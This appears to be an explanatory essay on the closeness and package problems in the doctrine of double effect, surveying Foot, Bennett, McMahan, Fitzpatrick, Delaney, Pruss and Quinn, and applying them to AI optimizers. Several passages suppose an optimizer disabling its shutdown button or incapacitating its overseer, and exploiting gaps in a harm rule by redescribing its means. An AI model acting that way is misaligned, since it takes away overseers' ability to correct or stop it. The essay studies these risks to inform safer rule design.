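# The closeness problem when double effect is applied to AI optimizers

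## Double effect, optimizers and the two questions

The principle (or doctrine) of double effect is a rule in moral philosophy for acts that do both good and harm. Under this rule, a harm is harder to justify when the agent intends it, as an end or as a means to something good, than when the agent only foresees it as a side effect. Catholic theologians developed the principle, and it has since spread to military ethics, medicine and law. Chief Justice William Rehnquist appealed to it in 1997, when the US Supreme Court rejected a claimed right to a doctor's help in dying but accepted pain relief that might shorten life.

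Double effect only works if there is a line between what an agent intends and what it merely foresees. Theologians and philosophers have long argued about where that line is. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to build double effect into machines. Some of these machines score each available plan and choose the one with the highest score, and it is not obvious that such a machine intends one part of its plan and merely foresees another.

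### From self-defence to four conditions

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, usually gets the credit for the principle. In the article of his *Summa Theologica* headed *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he considered Augustine's denial that a private person may kill to avoid being killed. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, one intended and one "beside the intention", and that the act takes its moral character from what the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life. If the attacker dies, that death lies beside the intention and the defence is lawful. Aquinas also required proportion, so a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his purpose. He held that only someone with public authority, such as a soldier in battle, may intend the killing, and that even the soldier sins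 if private animosity moves him.

Whether this is double effect in the modern sense depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". Vicente Alonso, a Jesuit scholar, argued in 1937 that Aquinas used the word only for the ultimate end of an act, which would leave a defender free to choose the attacker's death as a means to his own safety. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), replied that Aquinas elsewhere speaks of intending intermediate ends too, and that in this same article the public officer "intends" a death for the sake of the common good, which is to intend it as a means. The text seems to favor Mangan. But Alonso had noticed a difficulty that persisted for later writers. Physically, the attacker's death is often how the defender survives, or at least a condition of his surviving, so it is hard to call it a second effect that happens alongside the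 rescue.

Mangan's own statement of the principle became a standard one. A person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

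The second condition concerns the agent's intention, and the third concerns the order of causes. With human beings the two usually coincide, and one can ask the person what he intended. Mangan wrote that the principle was "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and he admitted that moralists who applied it to identical cases often reached opposite conclusions.

In the traditional Catholic version, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a weaker, secular version, in which what justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means to the same end. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe it as the view that the reasons against pursuing a good are stronger when the agent intends the harm as a means than when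 the agent merely foresees it. The weaker version is more useful for thinking about machines. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life harms the patient as a means, and few people object, but an absolute rule against harming anyone as a means would forbid the operation.

Neither version makes a harm permissible just because the agent foresaw it without intending it. In the usual medical example, a doctor gives morphine to a dying patient in pain, foreseeing that the dose will hasten death. (Specialists in palliative care report that opioids, given properly, rarely have this effect.) But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose could not justify it by saying that the death was foreseen but not intended. The good has to be in proportion to the harm. The agent must also look for less harmful ways of getting the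 same good, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that this includes accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. So finding that a harm was a side effect of a machine's plan would settle only one of these conditions.

### Plans, scores and side effects

A means is something an agent brings about because it helps produce the agent's goal. A side effect is something the agent foresees causing but does not bring about for the sake of the goal.

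An optimizer is a system that selects, from many candidate plans, the one that scores highest on some measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines it more strictly as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies and explicitly represents the objective it uses to score them. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it is. Likewise, a neural network that does well on its training task may or may not be an optimizer, because the training process searches for good networks but the network it produces need not search for anything.

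A plan is a course of action the system could take, and its score is the number used to rank it against other plans. The system scores a plan using its world model, which represents what its actions would cause. An effect counts as foreseen if the world model predicts it.

Take a program that chooses a night route for a delivery lorry. It has two candidate plans. The ring road takes 41 minutes, and a road over a bridge takes 33 but runs past a hospital, where the engine will wake some of the patients. The world model is a map with traffic predictions and a note about noise. The score is simply the travel time, lower being better, so the program picks the bridge. Crossing the bridge is a means, since it is what makes the trip short. The noise looks like a side effect. A silent lorry would have arrived just as early. (If the map did not show the hospital, the noise would be unforeseen, and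 any complaint would be about a careless map.)

Suppose the designers now add a five-minute penalty for waking patients. The bridge route's total rises to 38, still lower than 41, so the lorry takes the same road. But the total used to choose the route now includes the noise. Does that make the noise part of what the program aims at? Most people would say no, and would say that the penalty made the program more considerate. It is harder to say what in the program supports that answer, because the search returned only a whole route with its total.

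### Two ways to lose the distinction

The closeness problem is that one can describe a means so narrowly that the harm tied to it no longer counts as part of what the agent intends. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone sets out to kill the first mammal he sees at the zoo, which happens to be a human being. Its being human played no part in the plan, so, strictly speaking, the killer intended the death of a mammal and not of a human. Philippa Foot had raised the difficulty in 1967 with trapped cavers who blow up a man blocking the exit and protest that they never wanted him dead. Their protest is obviously sophistry, but it is hard to state a rule that explains why. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021) states the objection that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent need hardly ever intend harm, and double effect then fails to rule out conduct it was meant to condemn. Its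 defenders have answered that some harms are too close to the means to count as incidental, so an agent who intends the means also intends the harm. Fischer and colleagues call this notion of closeness obscure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

The package problem is the opposite one, that effects an agent merely foresees seem to count as intended. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, describes Ben, who will earn $3,000,000 for pumping poisonous gas into a house. After he starts, he discovers a family inside. He has nothing against them and would gladly spare them, but he keeps pumping for the money. People would ordinarily say that Ben foresees the deaths but doesn't intend them. Yet he considered the deaths and went ahead, so he seems to have decided on the pumping and the deaths together. If people intend what they decide to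 do, as it seems they do, then Ben intends to kill the family. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, shows that the problem is general. If a rational decision includes every important side effect the agent considered, and the agent intends whatever she decides, then no rational agent can consider such an effect and go ahead without intending it. The idea that honest deliberation is about whole scenarios comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, who denied that people intend everything they choose in this way.

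Rozeboom distinguishes this puzzle, the package problem, from the closeness problem. If the closeness problem has no answer, an agent whose means are described narrowly enough intends almost no harm, and double effect forbids almost nothing. An unsolved package problem has the opposite effect, because an agent that thinks before acting would intend every harm it took into account. An absolute ban on intended harm would then block nearly any plan with a foreseen victim. The weaker version, which requires a stronger justification for intended harm, would require it for every foreseen harm, so the distinction between intended and foreseen harm would no longer make a difference.

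### The two questions

Both problems arise when an optimizer has a shutdown button. The overseer is the person with the authority and the ability to shut the system down. If a shutdown would keep the system from its goal, a plan that leaves the button working carries some risk of failure, and a plan that removes that risk will score higher, other things being equal. This requires no hostility to the overseer, and the goal can be as ordinary as delivering parcels.

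Applying double effect to an AI optimizer raises two separate questions. The closeness question is whether any criterion can distinguish disabling a shutdown button from harming the overseer. The other question, which comes from the package problem, is whether a system that ranks whole plans contains anything that separates means from side effects. Answering one does not answer the other. Even a perfect criterion of closeness would have nothing to apply to if the system did not represent anything as a means. If the system did mark its means clearly, it could still define them so narrowly that they included no person.

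The answers matter to anyone who would write "do not harm people as a means" into an AI system, as people have begun to do. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses the example of a smart home that can, among other things, turn on the lights and try to evacuate the people inside. Its rule is double effect in nearly Mangan's form. The home may not intend a negative consequence, may not use one as the causal means to a positive one, and must do more good than harm on balance. To apply the rule, the model includes a list of each action's intended consequences. For turning on the lights, one of these is that people can see. Such a list is reasonable for a house with a handful of actions, but it assumes an answer to the second question, and nobody could write one out for a system that composes its own plans. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) instead tries to compute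 which effects are intended, by checking whether the goal would still come about without the things involved in each effect.

Guidance for language models tends to be looser. Anthropic instructs its model Claude to weigh the probability, severity and breadth of a harm, and whether Claude is the "proximate cause" (quoted in *Constitutional adapters*, 2026). Whether Claude is the proximate cause of a harm is a separate question from whether the harm is a means to its goal. The lorry directly causes the noise outside the hospital, but the noise is still a side effect. A plan can also rely on a harm that someone else carries out at the end of a long causal chain.

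D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, explains why rules of this kind attract designers. Deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, is popular with philosophers and the public, has well-developed formal logics, and often includes strong principles against harm. But he argues that an advanced AI system governed by standard versions of it need not be especially safe, because of what those theories permit or require. The closeness and package problems raise a prior doubt about whether a rule about means gives the system any definite instruction. This doubt is more pressing for an optimizer than for a person. Most people who could excuse a killing by redescribing it would never think of the excuse, or would be ashamed of it. An optimizer searches many plans and keeps the highest-scoring one the rule allows, and if the rule has a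 gap, the plans it considers include those that use the gap.

Three cases have the same goal and the same button but differ in what happens to the overseer. In the cut-wire case, the system disables the button and the overseer is not physically harmed. In the shared-line case, the act that disables the button also cuts the power to a medical device, and the overseer dies at once. In the incapacitation case, the system leaves the button alone and makes the overseer unable to press it, by an act that also injures the overseer.

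## The trapped caver and the terror bomber

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes a party of cavers who let a fat man lead them out of a cave. He gets stuck in the exit while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite and must either blast him out of the way or drown. In one version, his head is inside the cave and he will drown with them if they do nothing. In the other, his head is outside and rescuers will eventually free him.

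Suppose the potholers use the dynamite and then argue that they merely foresaw the trapped man's death, since they wanted only to blow him into small pieces. Foot called a version of double effect that accepted this argument "ridiculous". She objected that an event can be welcome under one description and unwelcome under another without becoming two events, only one of which the agent aims at. Even if there were two events, she argued, they would be "much too close" for the principle to treat them separately. She used that phrase about a surgical case discussed just before the cave story, which she told to show how odd the same reasoning would be there. She then asked what the criterion of closeness should be, and left the question open.

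The question is hard because an obvious test gives the wrong answer about the potholers. The test is that an agent intends a death if he would have to try again should the victim survive. It separates two other cases in the same paper. A judge can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed, so if the man survives the hanging, the judge must find another way to kill him. The driver of a runaway tram can avoid five workmen only by steering towards one, but if that man escapes by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver has no reason to kill him. Now suppose the dynamite throws the fat man clear, bruised and alive. The exit is open, so the potholers have no reason to kill him either. The test therefore groups them with the tram driver, as their excuse claimed.

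Whether the potholers intend the death is a different question from whether they may use the dynamite. Foot thought they may, at least where the man would drown anyway, and she saw the absolute rule's ban on doing so as a great objection to that rule. By the end of the paper she gave double effect only a minor role and relied mostly on the difference between injuring people and failing to help them. The criteria that later writers proposed apply only to the question about intention.

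### Civilians who need only look dead

The other standard case is a pair of pilots. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a terror bomber who bombs a city so that the enemy government, fearing further slaughter, will surrender. The strategic bomber (McMahan calls him the tactical bomber) attacks a military facility and foresees that some civilians will die. Modern war almost always kills civilians, so anyone who is neither a pacifist nor willing to condone terrorism must distinguish the two bombers. The usual proposal is that only the terror bomber intends the deaths.

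Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who worked on action and its consequences, denied in 1981 that even this much is clear. His argument goes as follows:

1. What an agent intends as a means is what he believes will help to produce his end.
2. The terror bomber's end is surrender, and he expects surrender because the government will lose heart.
3. The government will lose heart because it believes that many civilians are dead.
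4. It would believe this just as firmly if the civilians only appeared to be dead until the war was over.
5. The deaths themselves therefore do no work in the plan, and the bomber need not intend them.

McMahan illustrates the fourth step with a case in which the civilians, unknown to their government, sit out the raid in deep shelters and emerge after the surrender. Nothing in the bomber's plan has gone wrong.

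Bennett also looked for the difference between the pilots in what each would have done had he believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else changes along with that belief. If nothing else changes, both pilots fly, because one still expects morale to collapse and the other still expects the factory to burn. If everything changes that each pilot would infer from it, both stay at home, because the strategic bomber reasons that a raid which kills nobody must have missed. The pilots come apart only if the change runs forward, from the absence of deaths to its effects and not back to its causes. Then the terror bomber cancels the raid and the strategic bomber goes ahead. Bennett accepted that this was a real difference. He could not see why it should matter morally, given that both men would gladly reach their goals without killing anyone. (The 2017 attempt to automate double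 effect runs much the same forward check.)

### How far the argument reaches

McMahan calls the idea behind the argument the narrow conception of an intended means. On this conception, an agent's means may include only what she believes is minimally necessary for her end, under the description that moves her to pursue it. One could object that making the civilians look dead and killing them are the same effect under two descriptions. McMahan replies that a person can intend an effect under one description and not under another. For example, a pilot may intend to bomb the civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, who are among them. That reply is a little hasty, because the pilot does not know his cousins are there, whereas the terror bomber knows that his victims will die. The killer at the zoo is a better example, since he knew that his victim was human.

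The narrow conception, once accepted, is hard to confine to bombers. The judge needs the rioters to believe that the culprit has been hanged, so a convincing fake would do. Someone who murders a rich uncle for his money needs officials to think the uncle is dead, and someone who murders a witness needs the witness to stay silent. As McMahan points out, it is very rare for a person's death, strictly speaking, to be causally required for anything, so an agent could nearly always narrow her intentions until double effect's prohibition on intended killing no longer applied. Killing for its own sake would remain forbidden. The philosopher Alison McIntyre remarked that a principle based on such a narrow view of intention would prohibit only the plans of "sadists, torturers and psychopaths".

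Bennett had to work to find the thin description of what the terror bomber wants, but an optimizer starts with one. A plan scores well if it brings about some condition, such as the government's surrender. The score has no term for the people who die along the way unless a designer has added one.

McMahan raises a problem for the natural response, which is to widen the notion of a means to include the deaths. Suppose someone can survive a murderous attack only by firing a flame-thrower at the attacker at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that she may do so if she intends only to incapacitate him, while foreseeing that he will burn to death. McMahan finds this plausible. But if killing civilians is too close to making them look dead, then burning a man to death is surely too close to incapacitating him. A criterion that condemns the terror bomber will therefore tend to condemn the defender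 too, even though self-defence was Aquinas's original case for the principle. McMahan preferred to build on Warren Quinn's proposal, which is based on whether the agent intends the victim's involvement rather than whether she intends the harm.

### Killing as the chosen means

Several writers think that Bennett's bomber is mistaken about his own plan. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, argues that the bomber drops bombs to kill the civilians, kills them so that they will look dead, and wants them to look dead so that the government will lose heart and the war will end. The killing is therefore a means to his end, and he has mistaken it for a side effect. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, agrees and adds that the bomber could in principle have faked the deaths with holograms or mind-altering drugs, but chose to kill the civilians.

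The bomber may say he would be just as happy if, by some miracle, the shrapnel all flew into an empty corner and the blast only knocked people unconscious. Fitzpatrick argues that this shows only that he does not want the deaths for their own sake. The same is true of someone who shoots a fleeing mugger in the back with a shotgun and says he meant only to stop him. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work on intention Bennett also relied on, held that the facts about the means a person chooses determine which descriptions of his intention he has to accept.

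This seems to answer the argument in its first form. The fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because what an agent used can be his means even if something else would have served equally well. A commuter who drives to work uses the car as a means even if the bus would have got her there on time.

Still, the answer doesn't work for the trapped caver. The potholers do not blow him to pieces by killing him, so his death is not an earlier link in the causal chain. Fitzpatrick recognizes that the terror bomber can make a similar argument. He can say that he intends the bombs to strike the civilians' bodies hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths are a further result of the same blow. If the appearance of death does not come about through death, then the bomber also passes Bennett's forward check.

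The philosopher Mark Johnston devised a case, reported by Delaney, in which the deaths play no causal role in achieving the bomber's goal. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only a set of war-room screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. So the other side detonates the weapons over suitably small towns. The deaths don't even contribute to what the enemy sees, because the screens register detonations and not bodies. If double effect cannot condemn this bombing, it is of little use against terror bombing.

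### When one fact makes up another

Fitzpatrick proposes a criterion for these harder cases, on which the means and the harm are too close when the means constitutes the harm and does not merely cause it. One fact causes another when it brings about something distinct from itself, and constitutes another when it makes it up. A spot on a target, for example, makes up part of the target, so nobody can aim at the spot without aiming at the target. The explosion of the dynamite causes the fat man's death, but his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed, so the potholers cannot aim at blowing him to bits without aiming at killing him. The terror bomber's claim that he aims only at a certain impact on people's bodies fails for the same reason. The strategic bomber's case differs because the destruction of the factory causes the harm to people living nearby but does not constitute it.

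The criterion applies to facts, not acts. Many philosophers, following Anscombe and Donald Davidson, think that one act can have many descriptions, so that a driver's turning a trolley and her killing the man on the side track are the same act. If closeness meant identity of acts, every foreseen killing would count as intended, and Bennett rejected that version for this reason. Fitzpatrick instead compares the fact that the trolley is diverted with the fact that the man is killed, and these are plainly different. He also says that certainty is irrelevant, since a driver may know for sure that the man will die and still not intend his death. Logical entailment also fails as a test, because it does not follow by logic alone that someone whose skull has been crushed is injured. How often a kind of act occurs together with a kind of harm is irrelevant too.

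Fitzpatrick adds two restrictions: the agent must know about the relation, and the relation must be a natural one. Take a lecturer who fails a student, knowing that under university rules a fail removes the student's financial aid. The grade constitutes the loss of aid, yet it seems harsh to say that the lecturer intends that loss. Fitzpatrick suggests that the lecturer can disown the result because someone else made the rule, an excuse the potholers don't have.

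Timing also matters. A woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she runs, knowing that no doctor is within reach and that he will bleed to death by the next day. The cut and the death are separate events, so she need not intend the death. This defense seems weaker in the flame-thrower case, since the attacker's incapacity and his death arrive almost together, and the criterion would presumably treat it like the dynamite. Many injuries fall between a cut and an explosion, neither clearly separate from the death nor clearly part of it. Fitzpatrick accepts this and offers no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He says we can still recognize the clear cases, just as we can tell day from night despite dusk.

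That is fair enough about borderline cases, but the criterion also has trouble with more central ones. Fitzpatrick considers an area bomber who flattens a whole district to kill one militant. He holds that destroying the district constitutes destroying its occupants, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it, so this bomber intends the civilian deaths. Elsewhere he imagines someone who pulls away a plank while another man is standing on it, and there he holds that removing the plank merely causes the man's injury. He supports verdicts of this second sort by pointing out that two different objects are involved, but a district and a person standing in it are also different objects. If the reply is that a district includes the people in it, then a factory includes its night shift, and the strategic bomber intends their deaths whenever the factory is working. The bomber could answer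 that his target was the machinery and not the factory, but that would bring back the fine redescription that the criterion was supposed to stop.

Still, the criterion suits a machine in one respect. Apart from requiring that the agent know of the relation, it depends on facts about the world, which a world model might represent, and not on whether the agent would feel embarrassed to offer the excuse.

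### Closeness without an analysis

Delaney doubts that anyone will find a precise criterion and thinks double effect can manage without one. He first considers handling Johnston's case by stipulating that, for the purposes of double effect, anyone who acts to make people appear dead while foreseeing that this will kill them counts as intending their deaths. He rejects this because it changes the meaning of "intend" just to get the desired result. He calls the general mistake "backsolving". One decides first which act is wrong and then sorts its effects into intended and foreseen to match, so the principle explains nothing.

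Delaney makes a claim about intention itself, which he calls intention consolidation. When two effects are felt to be close enough, a person who intends one must also intend the other. The potholers either have a single complex intention, to dismember the man and kill him, or have two intentions that no rational person could separate. Either way, they intend to kill him, and the bombers in Johnston's case also intend to kill. Delaney insists that this applies only when the two effects are closely connected. He does not claim that agents intend everything they have considered, which would imply that the strategic bomber also intends to kill.

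He admits that both versions are uncomfortable. On the first, the killing is part of the means even though it is useless. On the second, which he prefers, the killing is an end even though the potholers find it horrible. He thinks people can intend things they do not want at all. This is true of some ordinary decisions, but it is a stranger claim to make about ends.

The approach also makes the strategic bomber's innocence depend on the details of the case. Suppose the munitions lie underneath a school, and the pilot aims at the civilians because their movements tell his guidance system where the munitions are. Delaney thinks the pilot has turned the civilians into targets and intends their deaths. He compares the pilot to fishermen who find tuna by casting their nets over the dolphins that swim above. But he admits that reasonable people may disagree about the dolphins, and an appeal to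 felt closeness gives someone who doesn't feel it no reason to change his mind. To apply the approach to an AI system, a designer would first have to decide whose feelings to consult.

Bennett later proposed his own looser standard. In the passage Delaney quotes, two things are bound tightly together when an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to have one without the other. People can easily imagine bombs with better aim, but they have no idea what it would be like to turn smithereens back into a person. The standard therefore rules out what the potholers and the terror bomber do but not what the strategic bomber does, which is the pattern most defenders want. Delaney objects that he cannot tell how to extend it to new cases, such as killing one of two conjoined twins who share vital organs. The standard also makes intention depend on what people can imagine engineers inventing, which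 changes over time.

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, gives up on any metaphysics of closeness and appeals to people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. No ordinary speaker would accept that the potholers had blown a man to pieces but had not intentionally killed him. This appeal may be enough for familiar acts, but it helps less where no shared understanding has had time to form, as with much of what an AI system can do to its overseer.

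### What a plan accomplishes

Alexander Pruss takes a different approach in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. He grants that the zoo killer intends only the death of a mammal, and concludes that double effect should be based on what agents accomplish, meaning what in the world actually fulfils their plan, rather than on what they intend. If Marcus kills Cicero to help Tully, not knowing that they are the same man, he does not intend to kill Tully, but he does accomplish Tully's death. Likewise, the death of the mammal is the death of the zookeeper, so the zoo killer accomplishes the zookeeper's death. On Pruss's principle, an act is intrinsically wrong on account of a basic evil it results in if and only if it accomplishes that evil. The zoo killer's act is therefore wrong even though he intends only the death of a mammal.

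Bennett had already posed a dilemma for proposals that rely on the identity of events. If events are as fine-grained as descriptions, then "the deaths of the civilians" and "the deaths of the civilians as a means to ending the war" pick out two events, and the terror bomber can claim to have brought about only the second. If events are coarse-grained, then the explosion of the bombs is the same event as their killing of the civilians, and the strategic bomber is guilty as well. Pruss accepts coarse-grained events but denies that they have this consequence. The explosion is not identical with the deaths, because it causes them and nothing is identical with its own effect. The strategic bomber accomplishes the explosion, which causes the deaths but need not be evil in itself.

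Under Pruss's criterion, the verdict in the cave case depends on whether the man's disintegration is his death or only leads to it. If the two are identical, the potholers accomplish his death and have no excuse. If he dies an instant later, it seems they do not accomplish it. Such a small difference in timing seems a weak basis for the verdict. Identity is also a stricter relation than Fitzpatrick's constitution, so Pruss's criterion may fail to rule out some cases that Fitzpatrick's would.

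The larger problem is that an agent can accomplish things she never had in mind. Pruss imagines a chief executive who tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract. The subordinate bombs a competitor's offices, and the executive has accomplished a bombing even if she did not expect one. Another man gasses what he takes to be a rat next door and kills his neighbour Jennifer. Pruss separates wrongness from blame, so he can say that this man did something wrong but may not be to blame for the killing. He adds a further principle to cover failed attempts. Some will feel that the result is no longer double effect, since one agent can now act permissibly and another wrongly with identical intentions and beliefs. Yet giving an optimizer a bare goal is much like giving the executive's order, and it is useful to have an account on which the person who gives such an order cannot disown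 the means.

### Where the dispute stands

Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argued that the principle does not need to be recast, because Bratman's account of intention already separates the intended from the merely foreseen. In 2015 Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the attempts to solve the closeness problem and argued that they all fall short. Stuchlik replied to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) and returned to the objection in a 2021 book, where he defends double effect but grants that a criterion of closeness has proved extremely difficult to specify.

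Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, complains that critics state the objection in different ways without noticing the differences. Lee argues that it may be strongest as a dilemma combining two of the existing versions, and that nobody has solved this dilemma. The cases above suggest why a solution is hard to find. A criterion loose enough to count the potholers as intending the harm they cause tends to count the woman with the flame-thrower as intending hers too, and a criterion strict enough to exclude her tends to exclude the potholers as well.

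Some defenders would rather keep the narrow conception and accept its consequences. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, holds that an agent intends only her end and the means she believes are necessary for it, even if another effect is certain and causally inseparable from them. Her example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He intends to absorb the shrapnel with his body, but he does not intend to die. This account of the soldier is attractive, but it is awkward for Fitzpatrick, since absorbing the blast of a grenade looks very much like part of being killed by it.

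But the potholers could make the same defence. They intend to move a body out of a gap, and the caver's death is no more necessary to that than the soldier's is to muffling the blast. Anyone who accepts the account but still wants to condemn the potholers needs another reason. Moschella's wider moral theory has other principles that could supply one, including a norm of fairness that forbids arbitrarily putting one person's good above another's, and a requirement that side effects be proportionate. A designer who built only the theory's ban on intended harm into an AI system would leave out the parts that could condemn the potholers.

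The table shows whether the agent intends the deaths under each criterion (or, for Pruss, accomplishes them). Entries marked "implied" follow from the criterion, but its author has not given a verdict on the case.

| Criterion | Potholers | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what is minimally necessary (the narrow conception in McMahan) | No (implied) | No | No | Double effect forbids almost nothing |
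| Unanalysed closeness (Foot) | Yes | Yes (implied) | No (implied) | No criterion; may also catch the flame-thrower |
| Constitutive relation (Fitzpatrick) | Yes | Yes | No, if the civilians are outside the target | Unclear when a target includes the people in it |
| Felt closeness (Delaney) | Yes | Yes | No, unless he uses the civilians to aim | Vague; makes an unwanted death a means or an end |
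| Inconceivable apart (Bennett's later proposal) | Yes | Yes | No | Hard to extend to new cases |
| What fulfils the plan (Pruss) | Yes, if the disintegration is the death (implied) | Yes | No | Agents accomplish things they never had in mind |
| The end and the necessary means only (Moschella) | No (implied) | Yes, if killing is his chosen means | No | Other norms must condemn the potholers |

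## The craniotomy and Quinn's test of involvement

A woman is in labour, and the fetus's head is too large to pass through the birth canal. She will die unless a surgeon crushes the skull to narrow the head and bring the fetus out. This operation, a craniotomy, kills the fetus. The surgeon needs the head to be smaller, but he doesn't need the fetus to die, and he would be glad if it somehow survived. Versions of the case differ on whether the fetus would live if he let the mother die. Philosophers contrast the craniotomy with a hysterectomy in which a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, knowing that the fetus inside will die.

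Defenders of double effect have traditionally allowed the hysterectomy and forbidden the craniotomy because they see the death as a side effect of the first operation and a means in the second. Many readers will reject that verdict because they put the mother's life first or doubt that a fetus has the moral standing of a person. But the pair poses a problem even for people who accept the verdict, because the death itself does not help save the mother in either operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dilemma for abortion and hysterectomy in general. The death is either a regretted side effect in both cases or part of the means in both, and the principle needs some ground for treating them differently.

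Pruss (2020), in *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*, explains that the philosopher Warren Quinn thought a rule against intending death would permit the craniotomy, since the surgeon intends only to reduce the size of the head, and that Quinn found this implausible. One could reply, as with the trapped caver, that crushing a skull is too close to killing, but Quinn wanted a principle that did not need a theory of closeness.

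### Involving the victim

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, stopped asking whether the agent intends the harm. He asked whether the agent intends to affect or involve someone in a way that will in fact harm them. He called harmful action of this kind direct agency, and his definition has three parts:

1. The agent deliberately involves the victim in something.
2. The victim's being involved is what furthers the agent's purpose.
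3. The harm comes to the victim at least partly from that involvement.

Harmful action is indirect if the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victim, or if what he intends does not contribute to the harm. Quinn's version of double effect requires a stronger justification for direct agency than for equally harmful indirect agency. A large enough benefit can still justify either.

The surgeon who performs the craniotomy intends to change the shape of the fetus's head. The change opens the birth canal and also kills the fetus, so his agency is direct even if he never wanted the death. The surgeon who performs the hysterectomy intends nothing for the fetus, and would remove the same diseased uterus from a woman who was not pregnant. The bombers differ in the same way. Even if the terror bomber only needs the civilians to look dead, as Bennett argued, he must still intend his bombs to strike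 them.

Quinn deliberately chose the word "involve", which covers more than physical effects on the victims. Fischer and colleagues quote his discussion of a case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which enemy leaders watch a city from afar and surrender when they see bombs explode over it. The explosion comes an instant before anyone below feels it, so the bomber does not need to affect the civilians physically. But he does need the bombs to explode over them, and Quinn counted that as involving them.

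The test also covers omissions. In another of Quinn's pairs of cases, doctors lack the resources to treat everyone who has a new and deadly disease. In one case they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the rest. In the other they deliberately leave the stubborn cases untreated to study how the disease develops. The untreated patients serve a purpose only in the second case. Quinn gave a broadly Kantian explanation of why this matters. A direct agent acts as if the victim were available for his purposes, and Quinn thought that people should suffer such harm for other people's purposes only if they agree to.

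### Obstacles and opportunities

McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, quotes Quinn's distinction between opportunistic agency, which "benefits from the presence of the victim", and eliminative agency, which "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the victim had never been there. The terror bomber would have no plan without civilians to bomb, whereas the surgeon would have no problem to solve without the fetus in the birth canal, and the potholers would have walked out of the cave if the fat man had not been in the exit.

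Quinn suggested that people would naturally find harmful exploitation harder to justify than harmful elimination. An opportunistic agent gets something from the victim that he could not have had alone, whereas an eliminative agent gets only what he would have had if the victim had been elsewhere. This helps explain why the contrast between the two operations seems weaker than the contrast between the two bombers, since the craniotomy is direct agency of the less objectionable, eliminative kind.

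Eliminative killing can be less objectionable than killing someone in order to use them and still be impermissible. McMahan imagines a man fleeing a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge on which a hiker is standing. If the man shakes the bridge to make her fall, he kills her eliminatively. If he runs onto the bridge, foreseeing that she will fall but ready to leap over her if she hangs on, he kills her as a side effect. McMahan thinks that shaking her off is wrong when it would save only one person, even though she is merely in the way (as an overseer with a shutdown button might be). McMahan adds that an eliminative killer still treats his victim as a means, because he escapes by killing her, even though he does not use her for anything.

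Another set of cases, which McMahan adapts from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins, shows how small the physical difference can be. A man must shoot a murderer to save his own life, and an innocent person stands in the line of fire. If she is behind the murderer, the bullet passes through him and kills her as a side effect. If she is in front and the man has a weak gun, he must first shoot her to get her out of the way, which is eliminative killing. But suppose she is in front and his gun can send one bullet through both of them. He needs the bullet to travel through the space where she is standing, but her body contributes nothing. One could argue either way about whether he intends to involve her, and Quinn had hoped to avoid such arguments.

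### Jack, Sam and the bomb in the library

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's distinction misclassifies cases. In their main example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam there. He makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack deliberately got Sam out of the library, Sam's absence served his purpose, and Sam died as a result of leaving. Jack therefore seems to meet Quinn's definition, although he aimed at nothing worse than a small deception.

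To answer the objection that Jack did not foresee the death, they change the story so that he knows drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one of them to kill Sam. They say that Jack now resembles the strategic bomber, but Quinn's test still classes him with the terror bomber. This comparison is doubtful because the strategic bomber gains nothing from what happens to the civilians, whereas Jack needs Sam to leave and achieves this by sending him down a road where Jack expects him to die. Jack looks more like the man who shakes the hiker off the bridge.

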